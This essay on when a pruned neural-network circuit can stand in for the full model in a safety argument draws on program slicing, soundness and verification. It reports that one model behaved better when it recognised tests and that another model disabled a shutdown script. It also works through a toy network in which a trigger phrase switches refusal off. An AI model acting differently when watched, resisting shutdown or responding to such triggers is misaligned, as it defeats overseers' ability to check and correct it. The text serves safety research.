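# When a pruned circuit can stand in for a neural network in a safety argument

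## Circuits, program slices and safety properties

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each internal part of a trained neural network computes and how the results combine to produce the network's outputs. In much of this work, researchers choose a single behaviour, cut the network down to a small part that still shows it, and study that part, which they call a circuit. Software engineers have worked in a similar way since 1981, when Mark Weiser presented program slicing, a method for deleting statements from a program while preserving the values that matter for some purpose.

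Both practices save effort, and in AI safety the saving could be large. A developer may want to argue that a model never produces some kind of harmful output, but the model may have billions of parameters, too many for anyone to read. A circuit may have only a few dozen connections, which a person can read or a computer can perhaps check exhaustively. But people will use the model, not the circuit, so the argument has to be about the model. Whether a finding about the circuit also holds for the model depends on exactly how the two are related. Weiser precisely defined the corresponding relation between a program and its slice.

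### The transformer as a computation graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in between. An embedding turns each token into a vector, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, and an unembedding turns the last vector into logits. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

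The residual stream is a vector at each token position that carries information between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another and adding its own output to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

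Because the stream is a sum, a late component can read the output of a very early one directly, so it is natural to draw the model as a computation graph. The nodes are the components, and an edge runs from one node to another if the output of the first is part of the input of the second. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use heads and MLPs as nodes and count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much circuit research has been done. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head receives the embedding plus 13 outputs from every earlier layer, and it receives them three times: as queries and keys, which determine where the head looks, and as values, which determine what it copies. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. Researchers who want more detail can make every neuron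 a node, but the graph is then far bigger.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph, run with everything outside it ablated. To ablate (or patch) a component is to replace its activation, the value it computes on the current input, with some other value. Something has to go in its place, because the components downstream still need a complete sum to work on. Hanna and colleagues write the rule edge by edge. If *z_u* is the output of node *u* in the current run and *z′_u* is the replacement value, then the input to a node *v* is

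Σ [ *i_e* · *z_u* + (1 − *i_e*) · *z′_u* ], summed over all edges *e* from a node *u* into *v*,

where *i_e* is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the others. With every *i_e* at 1, this is the full model. With every *i_e* at 0, the actual prompt has no influence on the output at all.

Three kinds of replacement value are common. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. This is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because a component may never output zero in normal operation, and the model can then break for reasons unrelated to what the component does. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, which can also be a value that never occurs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of points on a circle, whose mean lies at the centre. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt, usually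 one with the same wording except for a crucial detail. That output does occur, but the researcher has to construct suitable pairs of prompts.

Mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts and leave in place whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out. For example, in indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied task in the field, the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". If the replacement values come from sentences with the same wording but other names, they still carry the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. A circuit's output therefore depends on the values used outside it, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues,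 2026) evaluates each circuit together with its patching setting. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) writes *f_C*(*x* | *C̄* = α) for the output of circuit *C* on input *x* when everything outside the circuit, *C̄*, has the fixed values α. Below, *f* stands for the full model and *f_C* for the circuit with its ablation already chosen.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find a circuit. They collect prompts that elicit a behaviour, choose a measure of it, decide what counts as a node, and then patch repeatedly to see what they can remove. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time. It makes a removal permanent if this moves the output distribution further from the full model's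 by less than a threshold τ. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small prefers a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. Testing every edge is slow, so other methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients, or train a mask that switches components on and off. All these methods select the parts of the network that matter for the chosen task on the chosen prompts.

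A circuit small enough to describe in full comes from OpenAI. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, and then pruned them with mean ablation. One task was to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

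- In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
- An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to locate the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it decides between the two closing marks.

This is close to reading a program. But the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. The other 32 make little difference on the task prompts, but that doesn't show what they do on other text. When Gao and colleagues looked at the wider training data, only some of the nodes kept a single clear meaning.

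Definitions of a circuit differ in how much they assume. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, defines a circuit as the subgraph causally responsible for a behaviour, the mechanism the model actually uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues prefer to define it operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on the task. The operational definition suits a safety argument better, because it would be circular to assume at the outset that the circuit is the mechanism. Under this definition, the circuit's link to the model is its faithfulness, meaning how closely its output matches the full model's, by a stated measure on stated inputs. Hanna and colleagues state explicitly that faithfulness is the justification for studying circuits in place of the full model.

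### Program slices

The standard example of a slice comes from *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994). A short program reads a number *n* and computes the sum and the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*. Suppose someone cares only about the product.

| Line | Full program | Slice on `product` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read(n)` | `read(n)` |
| 2 | `i := 1` | `i := 1` |
| 3 | `sum := 0` | |
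| 4 | `product := 1` | `product := 1` |
| 5 | `while i <= n do begin` | `while i <= n do begin` |
| 6 | `sum := sum + i` | |
| 7 | `product := product * i` | `product := product * i` |
| 8 | `i := i + 1 end` | `i := i + 1 end` |
| 9 | `write(sum)` | |
| 10 | `write(product)` | `write(product)` |

For *n* = 4, the full program prints 10 and 24, and the slice prints 24. The slice omits lines 3, 6 and 9 because they can't affect `product`. It keeps line 5, which doesn't mention `product`, because that line determines how many times line 7 runs. A slicing tool finds which lines to keep by tracing such dependences back through the program text, without having to run the program.

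Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, gives the exact definition. A slicing criterion is a pair (*i*, *V*) of a statement and a set of variables; in the example, line 10 and `product`. Run the program on some input and record the values of all the variables just before each statement executes. Then strike out every entry except those for statement *i*, and within those, every variable outside *V*. The remaining record is the behaviour to preserve. A slice is any program that

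1. results from deleting zero or more statements of the original, and
2. whenever the original halts on an input, also halts on that input and leaves the same record at the criterion.

The second condition requires exactly equal values on every input on which the original halts. It is limited to those inputs because deleting an endless loop that has nothing to do with the criterion can give a slice that prints an answer where the original prints nothing. Weiser notes in a footnote that no method can rule this out in general. The problem doesn't arise for a single pass through a transformer, because the number of layers is fixed and the computation always ends.

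Weiser also proved that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. His example places an arbitrary computation just before an assignment to the variable of interest. The assignment belongs in the smallest slice exactly when that computation finishes, so an algorithm for smallest slices would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Practical slicers therefore keep any statement they can't rule out, and their slices are often larger than necessary. Circuit finders tend to remove too much instead. ACDC drops an edge when its measured effect is small on average over the prompts tested, even if the edge has a large effect on some prompt outside that set.

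Weiser describes a slice in his abstract as "guaranteed to represent faithfully the original program" within the chosen part of its behaviour. Interpretability researchers use "faithful" for something weaker, a degree of match measured on a sample. The analogy between slices and circuits is proposed here and is not taken from Weiser or the circuit papers above. Program statements correspond to components or edges, and the slicing criterion corresponds to the output quantity that the circuit must preserve. Deletion corresponds less closely to ablation. In Tip's program, the deleted statements are removed entirely and `product` keeps exactly the same value, whereas ablating a component leaves a substitute value in the residual stream that later components use.

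### Safety properties

The word "safety" has a technical meaning in computer science, narrower than its meaning in AI policy. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens while a program runs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make this exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states σ (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property *P* as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set. *P* is a safety property if

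σ ∉ *P* implies that there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, σ_*i* β ∉ *P*,

where σ_*i* is the first *i* states of σ. In words, every violation happens at some identifiable point, and nothing that comes afterwards can repair it. Alpern and Schneider contrast this with liveness properties, which state that some good thing eventually happens, such as that the program finishes. Every property is a combination of the two kinds.

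One of their examples carries over to neural networks almost unchanged. Partial correctness means that a program that starts in a permitted state never ends in a state that violates its specification. For a model *f*, let *D* be the input domain, the set of inputs that the claim is about, and let *B* be the set of forbidden outputs. The safety property is then

for all *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) ∉ *B*.

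Researchers who verify neural networks already work with this formula. Hadad and colleagues state the standard problem as a network, a condition on inputs and a condition describing unsafe outputs. The verifier returns "no" if even one input meets the first condition and leads to an output that meets the second. Because one counterexample refutes the claim, an average over many inputs can't establish it, and a model that behaves well on only 99.9 percent of *D* does not have the property.

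Here is an invented instance. Let *D* be a set of prompts that ask for instructions to make a nerve agent, written as templates with slots so that membership is clear. Define a harm score *h*(*x*) as the logit of a token that opens a compliant answer minus the logit of a token that opens a refusal, and let *B* contain every output whose score is *c* or more. The property becomes

for all *x* in *D*, *h*(*x*) < *c*.

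With *c* = 0, the claim is that the refusing token always ranks above the complying one. The score is crude, since a model can open with "Sure" and then decline, or open with a refusal and then comply. A score for the whole answer would be better, but the claim would then have to cover a separate pass through the model for each token. It would still be a safety property, because the model can't take back a dangerous instruction once it has written it. Checking the claim by trying every input is infeasible for all but the narrowest domains. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just twenty tokens.

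A circuit looks attractive here, but there is already evidence that drawing conclusions about the model from its circuit requires care. Zhang and colleagues took four circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, one found by hand and three by automated methods, and compared their answers under mean ablation with the model's. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. The model rarely made errors, with 225 in a separate test set of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always picked the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1 percent of that set and reproduce none of its mistakes. A wrong name is harmless, but in a model that nearly always refuses, violations of a safety property are also rare departures from its usual behavior, and only the inputs that cause them matter for the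 safety argument.

Suppose someone has shown that a circuit *C* satisfies *f_C*(*x*) ∉ *B* for all *x* in *D*. Does it follow that *f*(*x*) ∉ *B* for all *x* in *D*?

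## What a conclusion about the circuit says about the model

In general it doesn't follow. Ablation may remove exactly the part of the model that produces the harm, and the circuit then has a safety property that the model lacks. The inference needs a further premise about how the two are related, which program analysts call soundness. A circuit is sound for a property if its having the property guarantees that the full model has it too:

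if *f_C*(*x*) ∉ *B* for all *x* in *D*, then *f*(*x*) ∉ *B* for all *x* in *D*.

A guarantee requires a reason to believe the formula that doesn't depend on already knowing that the model is safe. If the model happens to be safe, the formula is true of every circuit, even an empty one. The grounds for soundness therefore have to come from how someone built the circuit, or from comparing the circuit with the model.

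On any single input, the circuit can be wrong about the model in two ways.

| | Model safe on *x* | Model violates the property on *x* |
|---|---|---|
| **Circuit safe on *x*** | agreement | missed harm |
| **Circuit violates the property on *x*** | false alarm | agreement |

A circuit with no missed harms in *D* is sound, however many false alarms it has. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, since a circuit that violates the property on every input is sound but useless. A circuit with a missed harm on one input is also technically sound if it violates the property on another, because then nobody would conclude from it that the model is safe. But people will investigate the violations and dismiss any false alarms. After that, only the absence of missed harms supports the conclusion that the model is safe on the rest of *D*.

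A false alarm is much easier to discover than a missed violation. When a check of the circuit finds a violation, it also provides a particular input, and running the full model once on that input settles whether the alarm is real. When the check finds nothing, there is no input to try. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises this in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) as an obstacle to proving that a model contains no circuit for deception: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He asks whether understanding 99 percent of the model would be enough, or 99.99 percent.

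### Slices of programs that crash or run forever

Software engineers ran into the same two errors when they began to verify slices in place of whole programs. Weiser's guarantee covers only inputs on which the original program halts normally. But engineers use a verifier to find inputs that crash the program, and they can't assume that every loop ends. *Cut branches before looking for bugs* (Léchenet, Kosmatov and Le Gall, 2018) works out what a verification result for a slice means in this setting.

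Their example is a program that computes the average of an array of *N* numbers in two ways and compares the results. Only every *k*-th number can be nonzero, so the first calculation steps through the array *k* places at a time. The second divides *N* by *k* to find how far to count. An assertion before each risky statement stops the program with an error if some condition is false.

A slice that keeps only the first average fails on an empty array at the check before the final division, because *N* is zero. The full program never gets that far, because the second calculation has already failed by trying to read an element that doesn't exist. A slice that keeps only the second average fails when *k* = 0, at the check before the division by *k*. On a non-empty array, the full program never reaches that check, because the first loop moves forward zero places at a time and runs forever. In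 both cases, the slicer deleted code that would have stopped the program or kept it looping, so the slice reached an error that the full program never reaches.

One remedy is to keep every loop and every risky statement that could run before the slicing criterion. The slices then become much bigger, because each of these statements brings in everything it depends on. Léchenet and colleagues chose to keep the slices small and prove a weaker guarantee. A relaxed slice contains the criterion and everything it depends on, directly or through other statements, by way of three relations:

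- data dependence, where one statement uses a value that another produced;
- control dependence, where one statement decides whether another runs;
- assertion dependence, which ties a risky statement to the check that guards it.

The guarantee is that if a program runs on some input up to any point, and the steps that are not in the slice are removed, the remaining steps are an initial stretch of the slice's execution on the same input, with the same values for the variables those steps use. If the program finishes without error, the remaining steps are the slice's whole execution. So a slice may run on further than the program, but it can't stop earlier or take a different path. The proof is by contradiction. If the two executions diverged, then at the first differing step either a condition came out differently or a statement read a different value. Both are impossible because the slice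 contains whatever the condition or the value depended on.

*Relaxed Slicing*, a website that accompanies the work, lists two consequences for verification. One rules out missed harms, because if no assertion in the slice ever fails, then none of those assertions ever fails in the program. The program's execution up to a failure is an initial stretch, so the slice would go through the same steps and fail as well.

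The other theorem describes false alarms. If the slice fails on some input, then on that input the program does one of three things:

1. it fails at the same assertion;
2. it fails at a statement that the slice leaves out;
3. it runs forever.

Running the program on the input shows which case applies, except that an endless run is hard to tell from a slow one. If the program should finish within a known time, all three cases indicate a fault.

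An error-free slice shows only that the assertions it contains hold in the whole program. In the averaging program, if *k* and *N* are both between 1 and 100, the slice for the first average has no errors, but the program still reads past the end of the array in the second calculation. Once a programmer fixes this, neither slice can fail, and since the two slices together contain every assertion, the whole program is free of errors. By analogy, a circuit for one kind of harmful output is no evidence about another kind, and a broad safety claim would need a set of circuits that covers every kind.

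Léchenet and his coauthors verified their proofs with the proof checker Coq. This took eight person-months and more than 10,000 lines for a small language with integers, fixed-size arrays, conditionals and loops. In first experiments with a testing tool called SANTE, relaxed slicing shrank programs by 51 percent on average, and by 97 percent in some cases, and sped up verification by 43 percent on average. The samples may have been small, since Chalupa and Strejček report in *Evaluation of Program Slicing in Software Verification* that two publications on the same approach evaluated slicing on only five and nine programs.

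Chalupa and Strejček ran a far larger test, with five verification tools on 6,571 C programs whose correct verdicts were known. One of their slicers could delete endless loops. Summed over the five tools, slicing raised the number of correct verdicts from 10,726 to 12,110. Wrong reports of an error rose from 829 to 1,031, and wrong reports that a program was safe rose from 142 to 158. These results are close to what the theory predicts. The extra false alarms come mostly from deleted endless loops, and a tester can rule them out by replaying each error in the original program. Under the theory, slicing cannot cause extra missed errors, so those 16 must have another source, such as bugs in the tools or in the slicer.

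These theorems aren't about neural networks, but the reason the error goes in only one direction is instructive. The code that the slicer deletes has no influence on the values that the remaining assertions test. It can only prevent the program from reaching those assertions, so deleting it can add failures there but can't hide any. A component outside a circuit isn't restricted in this way, so deleting it can also hide failures.

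### A toy refusal network

An invented network with two inputs is enough to show both errors. Let *s* be 1 if the prompt contains a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 if the prompt contains a trigger, a phrase that switches refusal off. The network has one hidden unit for refusal and one output for harm:

*r* = ReLU(*s* − *t*),  *y* = *s* − *r*,

where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The model complies with a harmful request when *y* is above 0. The last two columns of the table give the output of two circuits, one with *r* ablated to zero and one with *t* ablated to zero.

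| *s* | *t* | *r* | *y* (full model) | *y* with *r* set to 0 | *y* with *t* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (false alarm) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (missed harm) |

The full model is harmful only at (1, 1), where the trigger cancels the refusal. The circuit without *r* outputs *s*, so it is harmful at both (1, 1) and (1, 0). The result at (1, 0) is a false alarm, which anyone can dismiss by running the full model on that input. In the circuit without *t*, the refusal unit always cancels the request, so the output is 0 and the safety property holds on all four inputs, even though the full model violates it at (1, 1).

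Each circuit agrees with the model on three of the four inputs and is off by 1 on the other, so they are equally faithful by any score that averages the size of the error over the four inputs. On prompts without the trigger, the circuit without *t* matches the model perfectly, so a search based on such prompts would drop *t*.

The difference comes from how the ablated part affects the output. The refusal unit *r* is a suppressor, meaning that a higher value reduces harm. Cutting a suppressor makes the circuit look more harmful than the model, which leads to false alarms. The trigger *t* is a promoter because it raises harm by lowering *r*. Cutting a promoter makes the circuit look safer than the model, which leads to missed harms.

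This holds only if "cutting" means setting the component to a low value. Suppose a researcher replaces *r* with its mean over harmful requests that the model refuses. That mean is 1, so the output becomes *s* − 1 and the circuit misses the harm at (1, 1), even though *r* is a suppressor. For the circuit to err on the side of false alarms, a suppressor's replacement must never be higher than its real value, and a promoter's must never be lower. Zero is a safe replacement for *r* because a ReLU can't output less, and the safe replacement for *t* is 1.

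In a real network, the same neuron may raise the output through one path and lower it through another. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, found a way around this for networks of ReLU neurons with a single output. They split each hidden neuron into up to four copies and divide its outgoing connections among them, so that each copy can only raise the final output or only lower it. The network still computes exactly the same function. Then they shrink it by merging neurons of the same type within a layer. When they merge neurons that raise the output, the merged neuron takes the largest of the incoming weights from each source and the sum of the outgoing weights. In one of their examples,

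8 · ReLU(4*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 4 · ReLU(2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂) becomes 12 · ReLU(4*x*₁ − *x*₂).

At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the value goes up from 40 to 48. It can never go down, so the small network's output is at least as high as the original's on every input. If the small network's output never exceeds *c*, neither does the original's. Removing a neuron can also produce an upper bound on the original. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example with one neuron removed from a simple network.

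Elboher and colleagues build the check for false alarms into their algorithm. When the verifier finds an input on which the small network exceeds *c*, the algorithm runs the original network on it. If the original also exceeds *c*, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it splits one of the merged neurons, which brings the small network closer to the original, and repeats the verification. In the worst case, it restores the original network.

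The method was tested on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 hidden neurons. Splitting raised that number to as many as 1,200. In the runs that finished, the network used to reach the answer had 268.8 nodes on average, 13 percent fewer than the original's 310. That still made verification faster in most cases, because the time it takes grows exponentially with network size. The circuit that ACDC found in GPT-2 small for predicting later years kept about 0.2 percent of the edges. Node and edge counts aren't directly comparable, and the networks are very different, but the results suggest that a circuit with a guarantee may have to be far larger than the circuits in the literature.

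### The transfer rule

A circuit that someone found by ordinary pruning comes with no such guarantee, but it can still support a conclusion if its error is bounded. Let *f* and *f_C* now stand for the harm scores of the model and the circuit, and let the property be that the score never exceeds *c*. (With "stays below *c*" in place of "never exceeds *c*", the argument is the same.) The tolerance δ is the largest allowed gap between the two scores. Suppose that for every *x* in *D*

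|*f_C*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ and *f_C*(*x*) ≤ *c* − δ.

Then for every *x* in *D*

*f*(*x*) ≤ *f_C*(*x*) + δ ≤ (*c* − δ) + δ = *c*,

and the model has the property. The circuit has to satisfy a stricter threshold than the model, and the difference makes up for its error.

Take *c* = 0 and δ = 0.5. If the circuit's highest score on *D* is −0.7, the model's score is at most −0.2 everywhere on *D*, so the model is safe. If the circuit's highest score is −0.3, the circuit is safe, but the model's score could be as high as 0.2, so the model may not be safe. The result can still be useful, because only inputs on which the circuit scores above −0.5 could be harmful. If there are few enough to list, someone can run the full model on each.

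The derivation uses only half of the first condition, *f*(*x*) ≤ *f_C*(*x*) + δ, so the circuit's score can be any amount above the model's. In the toy network, the score of the circuit without *r* is off by 1 at (1, 0) but is never below the model's, so the rule applies with δ = 0. The circuit without *t* needs δ = 1, which means its highest score must be −1 or less. That score is 0, so the rule rightly certifies nothing. The networks that Elboher and his coauthors construct also satisfy the inequality with δ = 0.

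Soundness and faithfulness are therefore different properties, and a simplification can be exactly right about safety while getting most values wrong. In *Failure-Directed Program Trimming*, Ferles, Wüstholz and colleagues (2017) argue on these grounds that ordinary slices are poorly suited to safety checking. Their example program reads two arbitrary numbers *x* and *y*. If *y* is positive, it adds *y* to *x* until *x* is at least 10, and otherwise it subtracts 1 from *x*. It then asserts that *x* is above 0. Every statement affects *x*, so a slicer can't delete any of them. But the assertion can't fail when *y* is positive, so a trimmed program can stop in that case. Ferles and colleagues call two programs equi-safe if they fail on exactly the same inputs, which means no missed harms and no false alarms. Pruning a circuit the same way would mean keeping whatever affects whether the score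 exceeds *c* and ignoring how far below *c* it lies. Current circuit finders are instead designed to match the model's output on the prompts they use.

The rule has two requirements that published faithfulness scores rarely meet. First, δ has to hold on every input in *D*. If the gap is 0 on 999 inputs and 3 on one, the average gap is 0.003, but δ is 3. For small vision models, Hadad and colleagues have used verification tools to find circuits that provably agree with the model across a continuous region of inputs. Second, the gap has to be measured in the quantity the property concerns. A circuit that matches the model on the logit difference between two names in IOI has no known tolerance for a harm score. Even a tolerance for individual logits has to be converted before it applies to a score computed from them. If each logit is accurate to within ε, the difference between two logits is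 accurate only to within 2ε.

### Claims that compare two runs

Some safety claims are about pairs of runs. For example, a developer may want to show that a model behaves the same whether or not it appears to be under observation. A single run can't violate this claim, so the claim isn't a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but one pair of runs in which the model behaves differently is enough to refute it.

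Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Nanda's team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with evaluation from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. A circuit that left out whatever detects a test would have behaved identically in both conditions, and anyone who relied on it would have missed the problem.

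Let *x_o* be a request with signs of observation and *x_u* the same request without them. Suppose the claim is that the harm score rises by at most *c* when the signs are absent. If the circuit is within δ of the model on both inputs, then

*f*(*x_u*) − *f*(*x_o*) ≤ (*f_C*(*x_u*) + δ) − (*f_C*(*x_o*) − δ) = *f_C*(*x_u*) − *f_C*(*x_o*) + 2δ.

The slack is now 2δ, so the circuit's difference has to be at most *c* − 2δ. With δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, even identical circuit scores in both runs don't establish that the model's difference is at most *c*, because the model's scores could still differ by 1.

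A one-sided bound is no longer enough either. Suppose a circuit scores 5 on both inputs, while the model scores 5 unobserved and 0 observed. The circuit never scores below the model, which would be enough for an ordinary safety property, but it misses the model's large difference between the two inputs. Bounding that difference requires a lower bound on the model's observed score and an upper bound on its unobserved score. If the circuit's errors on the two inputs are similar, they largely cancel, and it may be better to bound the error in the difference directly than to add the worst-case errors for each input.

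### Is soundness too much to ask?

Most uses of slices and circuits don't require them to match the original on every input. Weiser's slices became popular as an aid to debugging, where a programmer has already seen an error and wants to find its cause. The slice only has to reproduce the error on the input that triggered it. If it leads the programmer to the wrong line, the fix won't work and the programmer will look elsewhere. Verification lacks this check because people don't usually investigate a reassuring result.

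Even in verification, practice is less strict than theory. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto on program analysis, observes that unsoundness is everywhere in practical whole-program analysis tools with any claim to precision and scale, and that their builders treat soundness as "an engineering choice". In *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues describe the adoption of sound tools as uneven, almost half a century after researchers laid the foundations. If engineers rely on unsound checks when they ship ordinary software, it may seem odd to hold a circuit to a stricter standard.

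Interpretability researchers disagree about how completely they need to understand a model. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes a pragmatic view. It has given up on near-complete reverse engineering, partly out of disappointment with progress, and now judges its work by results on concrete tasks. One of its main examples is the Sonnet 4.5 case, because a single vector was useful even though the researchers understood little of what was going on in the model. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a series of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied.

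That is debugging, and it didn't need a circuit. The behaviour was known, and the explanation made a prediction that could have failed. But the result covers only the prompts that the team tried, so it doesn't establish that no prompt makes the model resist shutdown.

Nanda accepts this limit. He does not expect interpretability or behavioural tests to become highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough, where "highly reliable" tentatively means something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences, in which interpretability is valuable because its errors differ from those of the other methods. This seems right as a general strategy, but circuits may contribute less than one would hope, because they can fail for the same reason as behavioural tests. If no prompt in a developer's collection contains the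 trigger, behavioural tests on those prompts will find no harm, and a circuit derived from the same prompts may leave out the components that respond to it.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on the sparse models at OpenAI, defends the aim of understanding networks fully. He compares current methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows at once how many of one's assumptions were wrong. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He wants circuits that are "truly necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. One test he has in mind is causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

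Gao acknowledges that this is far off, since the strongest measures researchers can devise give every existing method a score of zero, so they have to use weaker ones. He counts it as progress that the sparse circuits survive mean ablation with averages taken over all the training data, rather than over the task prompts as in earlier work. This test is harder, so passing it is better evidence. But these tests measure how much performance drops on sampled data, so even a perfect result would leave δ unknown on inputs outside the sample.

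So neither view is enough to support a claim that "this never happens." A developer who can't bound the circuit's error could make a weaker, probabilistic claim. A commenter on Nanda's post proposes another option, which is to run only the part of the model that people understand. If people use the circuit itself, the developer doesn't have to justify an inference from it to the full model. The difficulty is getting the circuit to perform well enough. Another commenter replies that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model that they address.

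A critic in the comments on Gao's essay doubts that anyone can fully understand a model. The critic argues that answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. A program slicer does show this for the lines it deletes, because it traces what the result depends on.

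## What the output of a network depends on

A slicer that traces data and control dependence needs an exact definition of each. Reps and Yang's *The Semantics of Program Slicing* defines the simpler one, data dependence. Statement *b* is data dependent on statement *a* if *a* assigns a value to a variable, *b* uses that variable, and the program can get from *a* to *b* without assigning to the variable again.

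The usual definition of control dependence comes from Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (1987). They draw the program as a graph whose arrows lead from each statement to those that can run next. Statement *b* post-dominates *a* if every path from *a* to the end of the program goes through *b*. Then *b* is control dependent on *a* if

1. some path leads from *a* to *b* on which *b* post-dominates every statement in between, and
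2. *b* does not post-dominate *a*.

In other words, one exit from *a* always leads to *b*, and another may bypass it.

A five-line program from Weiser contains both kinds.

| Line | Program | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read(x)` | |
| 2 | `if x < 1` | line 1 (data) |
| 3 | `then z := 1` | line 2 (control) |
| 4 | `else z := 2` | line 2 (control) |
| 5 | `write(z)` | lines 3 and 4 (data) |

Line 5 is not control dependent on line 2, because it runs whichever way the test comes out.

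### Following dependences backwards

A static slice is a slice that is valid for every input. To compute one, a slicer

1. puts the slicing criterion in the slice,
2. adds every statement on which something in the slice depends, by data or by control, and
3. repeats step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The process always ends because the program has finitely many statements. If the criterion is the value of `z` at line 5, the first round adds lines 3 and 4, the second adds line 2, and the third adds line 1, so the slice contains all five lines. If the program also contained the line `w := x`, the search would never reach it, so the slicer would delete it. A slicer that followed only data dependences would stop after the first round and keep only `z := 1`, `z := 2` and `write(z)`, a program that always prints 2.

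Reps and Yang prove that on every input for which the program halts, a slice computed this way also halts and computes the same sequence of values as the program at every statement in the slice. Masud and Lisper (2020), in *Semantic Correctness of Dependence-Based Slicing for Interprocedural, Possibly Nonterminating Programs*, point out that this goes beyond Weiser's definition, which concerns only the values at the criterion. The circuit equivalent of Reps and Yang's result would be that every component in the circuit has the same activation as in the full model, not only that the outputs match.

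### Why slices are too large

Suppose line 4 also assigns 1 to `z`. The program now prints 1 on every input, and lines 3 and 5 would be enough. The slicer still returns all five lines because it checks which variables each statement uses and ignores their values. This error is safe, since an unnecessary statement can't change the result. Ferrante and colleagues note that finding the exact conditions under which a statement runs, or the exact data dependences, is an unsolvable problem. But an analysis can find all the possible dependences, which include all the real ones.

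A chain of dependences can have no overall effect even if each dependence is real. In Weiser's example, a loop contains a test that uses `c`. If the test succeeds, the program copies `a` to `b` and sets `x` to 1. If it fails, the program copies `b` to `c` and sets `y` to 2. After the loop, the program prints `x + y`. So `a` affects `b`, `b` affects `c`, and `c` affects which of `x` and `y` the program sets. But for the value of `a` to reach the test, the loop must already have gone through both branches. By then `x` is 1 and `y` is 2, so the program prints 3 whatever the value of `a`, but the slicer still keeps `a`.

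Weiser used the halting problem to show that no algorithm can remove all such excess from every program. This limit doesn't apply to a transformer with a fixed maximum text length, because it accepts only finitely many inputs and always finishes. In principle, someone could find the smallest set of weights that preserves its outputs by trying every set on every input, but this would take too much computation to do in practice.

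### Weights as data dependences

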